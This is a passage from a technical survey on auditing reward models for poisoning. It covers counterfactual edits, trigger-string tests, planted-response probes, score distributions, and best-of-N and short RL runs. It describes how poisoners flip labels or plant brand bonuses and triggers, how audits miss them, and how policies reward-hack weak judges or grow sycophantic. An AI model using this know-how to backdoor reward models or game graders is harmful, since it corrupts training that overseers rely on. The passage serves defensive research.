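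Many rankings changed anyway. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the right answer always appeared in a LaTeX box and the wrong one always under a heading. Swapping the two formats cut one reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. Of the seven single-score models, the one with the highest original accuracy lost first place after 18 of the 28 transformations.

An auditor can use paraphrases as a control. If paraphrasing a response typically moves its score by half a point, a half-point change after adding a brand to one response is weak evidence that the brand itself affects the score. The auditor needs enough pairs to average out this variation, and should check that the brand's average effect exceeds that of a paraphrase.

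Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, turned this kind of comparison into a formal test. For each preference pair, they convert the margin into a confidence, σ(margin), the probability that the Bradley-Terry model assigns to the correct choice. They compute it before and after an edit and take the difference ΔM, which is positive if confidence fell. Two statistics summarize the N differences:

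$$\hat e=\frac{\text{mean}(\Delta M)}{\text{sd}(\Delta M)},\qquad \hat t=\hat e\,\sqrt{N}.$$

The effect size ê measures the loss of confidence relative to its variation across pairs, and t̂ measures how hard that loss would be to explain by chance. The p-value for t̂ is based on the assumption that a harmless edit would be as likely to raise confidence as to lower it. The test randomly keeps or flips the sign of each ΔM, recomputes t̂, and repeats this B times. If c of the B results are at least as large as the original t̂, the p-value is (c + 1)/(B + 1). With ten pairs that all lose the same amount of confidence, only the original sign pattern out of 1,024 possible patterns gives a t̂ that large, so the p-value would be about 0.001.

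A reward model fails only if the p-value is below the chosen limit and ê exceeds a tolerance that the user sets. Without the second condition, a model could fail a very large test because of a trivial effect.

Testing ten edits at a 5% false-alarm rate would give at least one false alarm about 40% of the time if the tests were independent. The researchers therefore adapted the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. In the basic procedure, the auditor sorts the ten p-values and compares the smallest with 0.5%, the next with 1% and so on up to 5%. The auditor then finds the largest p-value that is below its limit and counts the effects with that p-value or a smaller one as real. The adapted version loosens the limits for groups of edits in which real effects appear more common.

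Five of the ten edits changed the prompt by adding emphasis, spaces around punctuation, a meaningless username, a meaningless web link or typos. The other five changed the responses through synonyms, extra length, formatting, translation, or translation with formatting. On the chat part of RM-Bench, the paper counts 21 of 26 models as failing, but its detailed results show at least one significant loss of confidence for 22. Translation and synonyms did the most damage. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the strong open model from earlier sections, lost confidence with effect sizes of 0.55 for translation and 0.45 for synonyms, though longer and more heavily formatted responses raised its confidence. Models were much steadier on mathematics and code than on chat and safety.

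These failures also affected training. Zang and colleagues chose five low-risk and five high-risk reward models and trained two policies against each, one in ordinary conditions and one with the edits present. The second policy tended to win less often against the first when the reward model was riskier, with a rank correlation of −0.88. Choosing models from the two extremes makes the correlation look stronger than it would be across all 26.

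These edits may not involve a poisoner's target. Translating a response or adding a random web link does not introduce the brand, so a reward model with a hidden bonus for it could get the same result as an otherwise identical clean model. And since most of the models failed, failure is not evidence of poisoning. The statistics still work if the auditor replaces the generic edit with one based on a suspected target, for example by adding praise for the brand to the worse response in each pair and testing whether the model's confidence in the better one falls.

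For that use, the auditor should choose pairs of similar quality or test the margins directly. A three-point bonus lowers confidence by less than 0.01 when it cuts the margin from 8 to 5, but by 0.61 when it cuts the margin from 1 to −2.

### Triggers in the prompt

When the suspected target is a string in the prompt, the edit affects both responses at once, so the auditor should compare margins. For a safer response y_s and a more harmful one y_h, the two quantities are

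$$m_0=r(x,y_s)-r(x,y_h),\qquad m_t=r(x+t,\,y_s)-r(x+t,\,y_h),$$

where x + t is the prompt with the string attached. Rando and Tramèr plotted m_t against m_0 for their test conversations. In clean models, the points showed a strong positive correlation, because the string made little difference. In poisoned models the correlation was negative, and it became stronger as the share of poisoned data rose. The pairs on which the model had most clearly favoured the safe response tended to become the ones on which it most clearly favoured the harmful one.

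The plot shows whether the model is confidently wrong under the trigger or close to guessing, which an accuracy of 44% does not.

The auditor should run the same test with harmless strings of similar length and oddness. In the audit by Zang and colleagues, a meaningless username in the prompt significantly lowered the confidence of 12 of the 26 models. A string that only lowers confidence would move the margins toward zero, whereas the poisoned models' margins changed sign. A reversal under one string but not under similar ones is therefore hard to explain as ordinary fragility.

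Besides a suitable pair of responses, the auditor needs the exact string, or one close enough to activate the same behaviour.

### Planting responses that should lose

An auditor who suspects that safety judgments have been reversed doesn't need a reference model, because the auditor already knows which response should score lower. *Bait* (Huang, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to services in which a company trains a customer's language model with reinforcement learning, using rewards from the customer's own scoring function. The customer could undo the model's safety training by rewarding harmful answers, and the company sees only the scores.

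Their probe hides known harmful responses among the policy's own. By default, 6 of the 24 responses to a prompt come from a separate model that complies with harmful requests. The company then computes the reward divergence,

$$\delta=\text{mean score of planted responses}-\text{mean score of the policy's responses},$$

and treats the scoring function as harmful if δ is zero or more. In the experiments, the probe missed fewer than 10% of the groups of responses that a harmful function had scored. Against an opponent who knew about the probe and altered the scores to defeat it, the miss rate rose to about 30%.

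The false alarm rate started at around 75% and fell as training went on. The harmless tasks gave points only for correct solutions, and the untrained policy solved almost none of them. Planted and ordinary responses therefore both scored zero, and the rule counts a tie as an alarm. A reward model that gives continuous scores would rarely produce an exact tie.

The opponent's countermeasure would also be harder to build into a downloaded reward model. It lowers the highest score in a group, which requires all the group's scores, but a single-score reward model rates each response separately.

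Huang and colleagues studied functions that reward harm openly, not reward models with a hidden target, so their detection rates do not carry over directly. A reward model poisoned to favor praise for a brand would rate the planted responses normally, and one with a secret trigger would do so until the trigger appeared in the prompt. The probe could catch a broad reversal of safety judgments. Catching a narrow one requires planted responses from the affected type of request and a separate δ for each type, because the average over all requests could stay negative.

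## Score distributions and accuracy by category

Counterfactual pairs help only an auditor who already suspects a target. Before writing any, the auditor can re-examine existing benchmark results. A benchmark run produces a score for every response, but most users read only the overall accuracy. Accuracy within each category can reveal a loss that the overall figure dilutes, and the scores can reveal a bonus that moved the margins without changing any ranking. The results of both checks depend on how the auditor groups the data.

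### A safety attack in the category scores

*SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 preference pairs from two safety datasets. It then reversed between 0.5% and 5% of the labels, choosing the pairs that most strongly reinforced safe behaviour according to features inside the reward model, and trained new models on the altered data. The table gives accuracy on two categories of the original RewardBench.

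| Labels reversed | Safety, 1B model | Chat, 1B model | Safety, 3B model | Chat, 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| 0.5% | 83.1 | 89.1 | 86.9 | 90.8 |
| 1% | 79.7 | 89.1 | 84.2 | 91.1 |
| 2.5% | 78.1 | 87.7 | 82.2 | 90.8 |
| 5% | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |

Reversing about 510 labels lowered safety accuracy by 9.2 points for the smaller model and 8.0 for the larger one. Chat accuracy never fell by more than 1.7 points, and it rose in five of the eight cases. If accuracy in RewardBench's other two categories had stayed the same, an equal average of all four would have fallen at the lowest dose by 2.4 points for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger one. The larger model's average would have fallen less because its gain in chat accuracy offset part of its loss in safety accuracy.

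Reporting accuracy by category matters most for a precise attack like this one. When Shi and colleagues reversed 5% of the labels at random, safety accuracy stayed within a point of the clean models' and chat accuracy fell by about 5 points. When they chose the pairs by the reward model's own margins, safety accuracy fell to 77.7% and 81.1%, and chat accuracy fell to 57.5% and 54.5%, a drop large enough to notice without a breakdown by category.

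Category scores are noisier than totals, however. The standard deviation between seeds on RewardBench 2's Safety domain is 3.6 points, so an auditor who knew the average of clean runs could detect a safety drop of about 9 points with 80% power. If scores varied similarly in *SAFER*, the loss at its lowest dose is close to that limit. A loss of this size is still easier to see in the category than in the total, because a 9-point drop in one of six domains lowers the RewardBench 2 average by only 1.5 points. The published *SAFER* figures appear to come from single training runs, but accuracy fell further at every higher dose in both models, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

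Someone who downloads a reward model doesn't have the top row of the table for comparison, and a safety score of 86.9 beside a chat score of 90.8 isn't strange in itself. Among the 21 leading models that Malik and colleagues list, Safety scores range from 88.1 to 96.9, Ties from 67.2 to 90.6 and precise instruction following from 35.0 to 66.3. Because uneven scores are normal, a weak category gives the auditor little more than a reason to test further.

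### Four items in a slice

The attack in *SAFER* showed up on RewardBench because RewardBench has a category for what the attack damaged. Most targets would be a small part of some category. Suppose a safety slice contains 400 comparisons, and four of them (1%) concern one medicine. If poisoning lowers accuracy on those four from 90% to 40%, the reward model makes two extra errors on average, and accuracy on the slice falls by 0.5 points, which is less than its standard error of 1.5 points. Even if the model got all four wrong, accuracy on the slice would fall by at most 1 point.

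The same four comparisons are fairly informative if the auditor examines them alone. A clean model would get two or more of them wrong only 5% of the time, while the poisoned one would do so 82% of the time. But the auditor doesn't know which four to examine. Suppose the auditor divides all 400 comparisons into 100 topics of four and applies one rule to every topic:

| Alarm if the model gets wrong | Expected false alarms in 100 clean topics | Chance of catching the poisoned topic |
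|---|---|---|
| 2 or more of 4 | 5.2 | 82% |
| 3 or more of 4 | 0.4 | 48% |
| all 4 | 0.01 | 13% |

A rule strict enough to avoid false alarms misses the poisoned topic about half the time. With 20 comparisons per topic and an alarm threshold of seven errors, the auditor would expect 0.2 false alarms and catch the poisoned topic more than 99% of the time, but the slice would need 2,000 comparisons instead of 400.

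Dividing the data into finer topics also doesn't help if the poisoning depends on a different attribute. A brand bonus depends on the response, not the prompt's topic, so the auditor should also group comparisons by the names that appear in only one of the two responses. In the *RLHFPoison* experiment with "How" questions, grouping prompts by their first word would have helped, but an auditor would have had little reason to try it.

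### The same preference on two sets of prompts

A test of formatting that involved no poisoning shows how much a slice can matter. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) studied Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the leading single-score model described earlier, in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*. They had three language models write counterfactual pairs for seven formatting features, using 512 prompts from a broad mixture of public datasets and 64 synthetic prompts about how to do everyday tasks. The figures are the average change in score when the feature is present, with 95% confidence intervals.

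| Feature | Broad prompts | How-to prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Lists | 0.02 ± 0.14 | 2.30 ± 0.28 |
| Bold text | 0.39 ± 0.09 | 1.04 ± 0.17 |
| Italics | −0.60 ± 0.10 | −0.74 ± 0.17 |
| Exclamations | −1.02 ± 0.10 | −0.64 ± 0.18 |
| Links | −0.84 ± 0.14 | −0.10 ± 0.18 |
| Affirmative opening | −0.48 ± 0.08 | −0.86 ± 0.16 |
| Emojis | −2.20 ± 0.16 | −1.48 ± 0.20 |

The reward model showed no preference for lists on broad prompts, but on how-to prompts a list added 2.3 points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that turns an even comparison into a 91% preference for the response with the list. The penalty for links almost disappeared on how-to prompts. If 5% of the broad prompts had been how-to questions with the same preference for lists, they would have raised the average effect of a list by only 0.12 points, which is within its confidence interval.

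The result doesn't show a defect, since numbered steps often do improve instructions. The how-to prompts were synthetic and the broad ones were not, so topic may not explain the whole difference. But a poisoner could implant a preference that is similarly concentrated on one kind of prompt. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that their attack sometimes made the policy mention the name in nearly every answer, even where it was irrelevant, and suggested that an attacker might avoid this by targeting only certain prompts. A reward bonus limited to those prompts could average out to almost nothing on a broad sample, even if the sample included every response both with and without the brand.

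### Searching for slices automatically

Researchers who study image classifiers have developed methods that look for groups of inputs on which a model performs poorly, without needing a list of categories. *Domino* (2022) gives the example of a classifier that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. It performs poorly on normal X-rays that show a chest drain and on collapsed lungs without one, as one would expect if it relies on the drain. A reward model with a brand bonus would fail in a similar way, by ranking poor responses that name the brand above good responses that don't.

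*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) gives a formal version. For a loss ℓ and a threshold ε, a slice S qualifies if

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid S] > \mathbb{E}[\ell] + \varepsilon,$$

and its members should be as coherent as possible, so that a person can interpret them. For a reward model, ℓ could be 1 when the model ranks a comparison wrongly and 0 otherwise. Many methods represent each example as a list of numbers that encodes its content, group similar examples and look for groups with many errors.

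The paper recommends using validation data because a model usually fits its training data too well to make informative mistakes there. Validation data is also better for checking a poisoned reward model because the training labels include the attacker's. A model that has learned the attack ranks the poisoned pairs as the attacker labeled them, so a search of the training data would count them as successes.

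Low accuracy on an automatically discovered slice can also be due to chance. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) notes that a model may do badly on the examples a method has grouped together but not on all examples of the same concept. If the method returns six badly ranked comparisons that mention a soft drink, the auditor should measure accuracy on every comparison that mentions it. The paper recommends using automatic discovery to generate hypotheses and checking them with its own approach, which uses a named criterion to find all relevant examples. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) compared two discovery methods with a baseline that picks misclassified images at random. An auditor needs such a baseline too, because people can see a pattern in almost any handful of mistakes.

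None of these four papers tested a poisoned reward model. Slice discovery would also have to detect the poisoned topic from very few extra errors, as in the calculation above. A clean model with 90% accuracy makes about 40 errors on the 400 comparisons, and the poisoned topic adds two.

### Centring scores within each prompt

An auditor can also plot the scores themselves, but must first make them comparable across prompts, because each prompt's scores can include an arbitrary constant. One prompt's responses might score 7, 6 and 5 and another's −1, −2 and −3. The highest raw scores would all come from the first prompt, even though the gaps between scores, and therefore the reward model's preferences, are the same for both.

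The auditor can remove the constant by subtracting the average for the prompt. With k responses to prompt x,

$$\tilde r(x,y_i)=r(x,y_i)-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} r(x,y_j).$$

Both prompts in the example then give 1, 0 and −1. Centring requires at least two responses per prompt, and it hides part of any bonus because the bonus also raises the average. A bonus of b appears as ¾b if one of four responses mentions the brand, and disappears if all four do. When the auditor is examining a particular name, subtracting the average of the responses that don't mention that name works better.

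A measure can depend on the constant in less obvious ways. To measure how far their image attack had shifted a reward model, Duan and colleagues applied the sigmoid function σ to each score, then compared averages for images with and without the target feature. Scores of 0 and 1 differ by 0.23 after this step, but adding 5 to both reduces the difference to 0.004. Duan and colleagues also reported how often the image with the feature scored higher, which doesn't depend on the constant.

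### What a bonus does to the plots

A brand bonus of b raises a comparison's margin by b if only the preferred response mentions the brand, lowers it by b if only the rejected response does, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. If the cases where it rises and falls are equally common, the average margin stays the same and the histogram of margins becomes slightly wider. If those two cases are plotted separately, their averages are 2b further apart than they would be without the bonus. Accuracy falls only where the bonus makes a rejected response win, and it can rise where the brand appears in a preferred response that would otherwise have lost.

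Suppose the auditor scores five responses to each of 2,000 prompts. Forty of the 10,000 responses mention Larkfield, the invented egg brand, with at most one per prompt. The auditor centres each score by subtracting the mean score of the same prompt's responses that don't mention Larkfield. Suppose also that the clean model's centred scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, whether or not the response mentions the brand. A poisoned model adds 1.5 points to the forty Larkfield responses and is otherwise identical.

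| Centred score | All responses, clean model | All responses, poisoned model | Larkfield, clean model | Larkfield, poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below −1 | 1,587 | 1,581 | 6 | 0 |
| −1 to 0 | 3,413 | 3,401 | 14 | 2 |
| 0 to 1 | 3,413 | 3,409 | 14 | 10 |
| Above 1 | 1,587 | 1,609 | 6 | 28 |

The two overall histograms would look the same. The largest change is 22 responses in the top band, less than the variation of about 37 expected between random samples. The overall average rises by 0.006 points, while the average for Larkfield responses rises from 0 to 1.5, more than nine times its standard error of 0.16.

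In the clean model, the top 1% of responses score above 2.33. The bonus lifts about eight of the forty Larkfield responses above that score, along with about 100 ordinary ones already there. A person who read all 108 would find the brand in one of every 13 responses, compared with one in 250 overall, and might notice it even without suspecting it. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, advises developers to track score distributions during training and to examine responses with unusually high rewards but weak independent support.

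An auditor who has no particular name in mind can still look for a bonus by extracting every name from the responses, computing the average centred score for each and sorting the list. Among 1,000 names with no real differences, the highest average would typically be a little over three standard errors above zero, so Larkfield would stand out. But real names do differ in average score even without poisoning. For example, a response that names a product may score higher because it is more specific.

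The poisoning experiments of Baumgärtner and colleagues give some idea of how much clean models vary between names. The rate at which these models scored praise above the preferred reply had a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points across the six names, on both datasets. Poisoning raised the average rate by about eight standard deviations on HH-RLHF and nearly four on the Reddit data. Six names give only a rough estimate of the spread, and a list of thousands would include some clean names that far from the average. The researchers also inserted the names into replies to thousands of prompts, while an existing dataset may mention a given company only twice.

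### Tests on poisoned data and models

The closest thing to a test of grouped scores comes from image reward models. Duan and colleagues poisoned two types of model with six targets each, such as a preference for strawberries when the prompt asks for fruit. On their σ-based measure, preference for the target feature ranged from −0.163 to 0.034 in the clean models and from 0.205 to 0.640 in the poisoned ones, so any cutoff between 0.034 and 0.205 would have separated all twelve poisoned results from the clean ones. But the researchers grouped the images by the feature they had planted, under the prompts they had targeted, and an auditor would have had to guess both the feature and the prompts.

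Their test without that knowledge, which looked for poisoned pairs in the training data, performed badly. They scored poisoned and clean pairs with a clean reward model and tried two rules. The first flagged pairs whose preferred image had an unusually low score, and the second flagged pairs with an unusually low margin. With the cutoff set to flag 5% of clean pairs, the first rule caught 8.6% of the poisoned pairs and the second caught 4.5%, slightly worse than picking pairs at random. Few poisoned pairs had unusually high scores either, so checking both tails didn't help. In a dataset of 45,000 pairs with 2% poisoned, the first rule would flag about 77 poisoned pairs and 2,200 clean ones.

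This attack needs no false labels. Reversed labels on text should be easier to catch, because a clean reward model would give many of those pairs a strongly negative margin, but this advantage may disappear without a clean model. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) reversed 0.3% of the labels in a safety dataset to promote or demote target responses. They trained a reward model on the poisoned data, removed the pairs with the most negative margins (the highest loss), and trained again. The attack remained almost 100% successful, even though they removed one and a half times as many pairs as the attacker had altered. Removing pairs with unusual text embeddings didn't help either.

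A likely reason is that the reversed labels agreed with one another. The dataset has many near-identical responses, and the attack reversed labels on those most similar to its target. A reward model that learns the reversed pattern gives the relabeled pairs positive margins, so they no longer look like errors. The same filter had some effect on reward models for Atari games, where Wu, Wang and colleagues found the attacks less successful even without the filter.

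These experiments tested filters for training data or measured a target the researchers already knew. Nobody appears to have published a blind test in which auditors try to tell clean reward models from poisoned ones by their score distributions. Rando and Tramèr released their poisoned models, and *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) used one of them, poisoned at 10%, to study how a repair changes the margins. That experiment started from comparisons the model had ranked correctly, so it doesn't show what an auditor would see in an ordinary histogram. The released models would also be a poor choice for a blind test, because an existing dataset would almost certainly not contain their trigger.

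## Short optimization runs as an audit

The checks described so far use responses that already exist or that the auditor writes. An auditor can also take a language model that nobody will deploy, optimize it briefly against the suspect reward model, and look at what it starts to write. If the reward model overrates something the language model occasionally produces, optimization makes it more common, so the auditor doesn't have to think of it in advance.

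Lamparth and colleagues recommend that anyone who claims to have removed a bias from a reward model test it with best-of-N or a short reinforcement learning run from a fixed starting policy. They also advise repeating the test with a starting policy from another model family, because the same reward model can produce different outcomes with different policies.

### Best-of-N on 1,000 prompts

Best-of-N requires no training, because the auditor only samples and scores responses. The highest-scoring responses are like samples from a mildly optimized policy, and N limits how far that policy can move from the original.

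To see how far, give each response a percentile u, its rank by reward among everything the policy might write for that prompt. Ordinary samples have percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 1. The highest of N such percentiles has density Nu^(N−1), so best-of-N multiplies the probability of a response at percentile u by that amount. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winners:

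$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1}\,\log\!\big(N u^{N-1}\big)\,du=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}.$$

For N = 32, the formula gives about 2.5 nats. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this is only an upper bound, though many papers treat the formula as exact. If a policy has only two answers, both equally likely, the divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large N is. The formula is nearly exact when every response is so unlikely that the policy hardly ever repeats itself, as is normal for answers of several sentences.

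If optimization changed only how often a brand appears, 2.5 nats would be enough to raise its share from 0.1% to 46%. Best-of-32 can raise it only to about 3%, the limit given earlier, because the brand has to appear among the 32 samples to be selected.

Over 1,000 prompts, a reward model that gives the brand no bonus would pick a response mentioning it about once, and one that always ranks such responses first would do so about 31 times. Most bonuses would produce a count between these two. The middle column of the next table uses the Larkfield eggs example from the previous section, where scores for the same prompt have a standard deviation of 1 and praise for Larkfield adds 1.5 points.

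| Share of samples that mention the brand | Wins if the reward model is indifferent | Wins with a 1.5-point bonus | Wins if it always favours the brand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 10 | 31 |
| 1% | 10 | 94 | 275 |

If 0.1% of responses mention Larkfield, an auditor who raises the alarm at five or more winners that mention it would catch the 1.5-point bonus about 97% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 0.4%. But this auditor already suspects Larkfield and would do better to examine the scores of all 32 or so responses that mention it, including the losers. Selection is more useful to an auditor who suspects nothing in particular. It reduces 32,000 responses to 1,000 and makes the brand ten times as common, though a reader could still miss it because only about one winner in 100 mentions it.

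Larger batches further increase the brand's share of winning responses. If the same 32,000 samples were divided into 250 batches of 128, responses mentioning the brand would win about 30 batches if the reward model always ranked them first, and five with the 1.5-point bonus. Five wins in 250 batches is twice the previous rate, but the total number of wins is lower because each response mentioning the brand has to beat 127 others instead of 31.

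### Three rounds against poisoned reward models

Baumgärtner and colleagues counted how often their policy mentioned the target after each of three rounds of best-of-32 sampling and fine-tuning. The table gives seven of their 24 combinations of name, sentiment and dataset. The second column is the percentage of comparisons in which the reward model scored the target response above the one people had preferred. The columns after it give the percentage of the policy's replies that mentioned the name with the intended sentiment.

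| Target | Reward model favours target | Before optimization | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refugees, praise, HH-RLHF | 95.4 | 3.1 | 20.2 | 78.6 | 99.7 |
| Shell, criticism, HH-RLHF | 86.7 | 1.5 | 5.1 | 18.5 | 52.2 |
| Coca Cola, criticism, HH-RLHF | 71.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 11.2 |
| Pfizer, criticism, HH-RLHF | 77.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Pfizer, praise, SHP | 94.6 | 29.8 | 96.1 | 99.7 | 99.5 |
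| Coca Cola, praise, SHP | 94.0 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 5.4 | 6.1 |
| Shell, criticism, SHP | 91.6 | 5.3 | 6.6 | 4.0 | 3.0 |

The researchers counted an attack on the policy as successful if the share of replies containing the targeted praise or criticism was rising and reached at least 10% by the third round. By that standard, 18 of the 24 attacks succeeded. On HH-RLHF, praise for each of the six names ended up in more than 99% of replies, while criticism never exceeded about 75% on either dataset. The change was often visible after one round, when the share had at least doubled in 16 of the 24 cases.

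Every attack succeeded if the policy produced the target in more than 5.3% of replies before optimization. In all but one of the successful attacks, the reward model favoured the target response in at least 82.8% of comparisons. The exception was criticism of Coca Cola on HH-RLHF. Baumgärtner and colleagues concluded that an attacker who can poison only the reward model would probably need a name that a clean policy already mentions more than 5.3% of the time. That rule seems too strict, because six of the twelve combinations that started at or below 5.3% also succeeded. Praise for refugees, for example, rose from 3.1% to almost every reply.

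Exceeding the second threshold didn't guarantee that the policy would adopt the targeted behavior either. On SHP, the reward models for both Coca Cola attacks and the Shell criticism attack exceeded it, but the policy never adopted the behavior. The threshold was based on comparisons of replies written by PaLM 2, and the policy's mentions of these names may have read differently or fitted the question less well. An optimization audit can therefore miss a reward bonus that counterfactual pairs would reveal.

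These results are also more favourable than an auditor should expect. The attackers had poisoned the data used to fine-tune the starting policy as well as the reward model's data, so the policy had already learned to mention the names. An auditor's own policy would not have had this training. If it mentioned a company once in 10,000 answers, that company would win about three batches in 1,000 even if the reward model always favoured it.

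### Two reward models, one set of samples

Baumgärtner and colleagues also had a clean reward model choose the winners from the poisoned policy's responses. After the initial fine-tuning and after the first round, it rarely picked responses that mentioned the target, although they were available and the poisoned reward model preferred them. It started picking them only once most of the available responses mentioned the target.

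The researchers proposed training the reward model and the policy on data from different sources as a defence, which also suggests an audit. The auditor scores the same samples with the suspect reward model and a clean reference model, then compares the two sets of highest-scoring samples. Both sets come from the same policy and prompts, so a word that is common in only one of them reflects a difference between the reward models. A program can make this comparison for every word or name, so the auditor doesn't need to suspect a particular target first.

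Suppose that for ten prompts only the suspect model's winner mentions Larkfield, and for one prompt only the reference model's winner does. If the two models were equally likely to favour the name, a split at least this lopsided towards the suspect would happen about once in 170 tries. That would be convincing if only one suspected name were being tested, but a list of thousands of words would contain several such splits by chance. A split of 31 to one would happen about once in 130 million tries, so it would stand out even in a list that long.

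The comparison can't distinguish poisoning from ordinary differences between reward models. Two clean models may differ in how much they reward lists, apologies or product names, and the auditor would find those differences too. Using several reference models helps, as it does with counterfactual pairs.

### What a short reinforcement learning run adds

Best-of-N chooses only among responses the starting policy already writes. Reinforcement learning changes the policy during the run, so a feature that earns a little extra reward early on can become common later. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm for this, samples several responses to a prompt and scores them. It subtracts the group's average from each score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and makes the above-average responses more likely.

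Lamparth and colleagues used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, against the Skywork reward model described earlier. In some runs they penalized length by subtracting λ points for every 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They trained four policies at each of three values of λ, running each policy for 600 steps. TriviaQA is a set of open-ended factual questions, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

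| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average confidence the policy stated | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

The largest penalty shortened the answers as intended, but TriviaQA accuracy fell from 0.56 to 0.41 while the policy's stated confidence in its answers rose slightly. Neither measure changed in the runs without a penalty, so the penalty caused the change, not reinforcement learning alone. The correction would have looked successful to someone who checked only length and MMLU.

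This experiment tested a deliberate change to the reward, not poisoning, but an auditor can copy its design. The runs with λ = 0 served as the control. For a suspect reward model, the control would be an identical run against a clean reference model. Using several seeds also matters, because even with four policies at λ = 8, the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy ran from 0.29 to 0.52.

A rare target has few chances to appear in a run this short. The settings imply one prompt and four responses per step, or about 2,400 responses. If 0.1% of responses mention the brand at the start, only two or three in the whole run would mention it unless training made such mentions more common.

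How many opportunities a policy needs is a question that Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied for a different kind of evaluator. They used GRPO to train a small model on mathematics problems, with another language model judging whether each answer was correct. Such judges sometimes accept junk, such as a lone opening bracket or the words "Thought process:". The researchers taught the starting policy to produce 14 kinds of junk at various low rates, and measured how often each judge accepted each kind. They then calculated a pattern's exposure, the number of rewarded examples expected in each training step at the start:

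$$\text{exposure}=256\times(\text{share of responses with the pattern})\times(\text{share of these the judge accepts}),$$

where 256 is the number of responses per step. In the main experiment the policy learned to exploit a pattern in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first one it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. Ranking patterns only by how readily the judge accepted them identified the right one in six. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold within 300 steps.

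A brand mentioned in 0.1% of responses and always rewarded would have an exposure of 0.26, less than a seventh of that minimum. The exploited patterns had each been rewarded 234 to 804 times before they took hold. At 0.26 rewards per step, that would take roughly 900 to 3,100 steps, or somewhat fewer once the pattern began to spread. The comparison is loose because a judge that accepts or rejects an answer differs from a reward model that adds a bonus to a graded score. Lyu and colleagues also counted a pattern as exploited only after it had risen by at least five percentage points, and an auditor who counts mentions could notice a smaller rise. Still, seeing no rise in 300 steps is weak evidence against poisoning if the policy rarely produces the target.

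The choice of prompts also matters, because in their results exploitation occurred only on problems the policy usually got wrong. When most honest answers fail, an accepted junk answer is often the only rewarded response in its group, so dividing by the group's standard deviation gives it a large advantage. For the same reason, a brand bonus should have the most influence on prompts where the policy's other responses all score about the same.

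### Letting the reward model steer the search

Sampling whole responses until a target appears is slow. REFORM, the method in Pathmanathan and Huang's *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2026), uses the reward model to choose the words instead. It looks for good responses the reward model scores too low and bad ones it scores too high.

To find an overrated bad response, they start with a policy π⁻ trained on reversed preferences, so that what it writes is usually bad. At each position the policy proposes its k most likely next tokens, and the method picks the token v that maximizes

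$$r(x,\,y_{<i}\,v)+\alpha\log\pi^-(v\mid x,\,y_{<i}),$$

where y with the subscript < i is the response so far and α controls how strongly the search favours fluent text. For an underrated good response, the method starts with a well-behaved policy and picks tokens that lower the score. A bad response counts as a failure of the reward model if it outscores the response people preferred, and a good one counts if it scores below the response they rejected.

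An earlier version of the paper, *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025), compared REFORM's search with random edits and with the attribute-based rewriting of Jiang and colleagues. All three methods found bad responses that scored too high. REFORM also found many good responses that scored too low, while the other two found few. In one illustration, the good response warns that it's "DANGEROUS" to make a "BOMB".

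The researchers then added corrected examples based on 5% of the training pairs and retrained the reward model. The retrained model was more stable on average when they padded responses or misspelled or repeated harmful words, but it did slightly worse when they capitalized such words. The 2026 version reports an average improvement in robustness of 35% to 45%. Clean accuracy fell only slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. With 512 test pairs, the standard error was about two points.

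Nobody appears to have tried REFORM on a poisoned reward model. It could reach a brand faster than sampling, because the name only has to appear once among the k most likely next tokens for the reward model to select it. But the method scores unfinished sentences with a model trained on complete responses, and a bonus for praise may not appear until the praise is complete. Pathmanathan and Huang also note that the search can't cover every possible failure, and that it produces examples of failures without explaining them. An auditor would have to read the examples and work out what they have in common.

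### Telling poisoning from ordinary drift

Policies drift even when nobody has tampered with the reward model. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026), ordinary PPO raised the average response length of Llama-2-7B from 148 to 346 tokens. In a separate test, the model gave in to users' mistaken objections in 72% of cases, up from 36%. The reward models had no planted target, so an auditor who concluded from either change that somebody had poisoned the data would be wrong.

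A parallel run against a clean reference model removes much of this problem, but not all of it, since both policies' answers should become longer and more flattering. Beigi and colleagues also trained a policy to exploit tests of its code, and it became more sycophantic although nothing had rewarded sycophancy. A feature can therefore become more common in a policy's answers without directly raising the reward model's score. Before attributing a feature to the reward model, the auditor should write counterfactual pairs to check that the feature raises the score.

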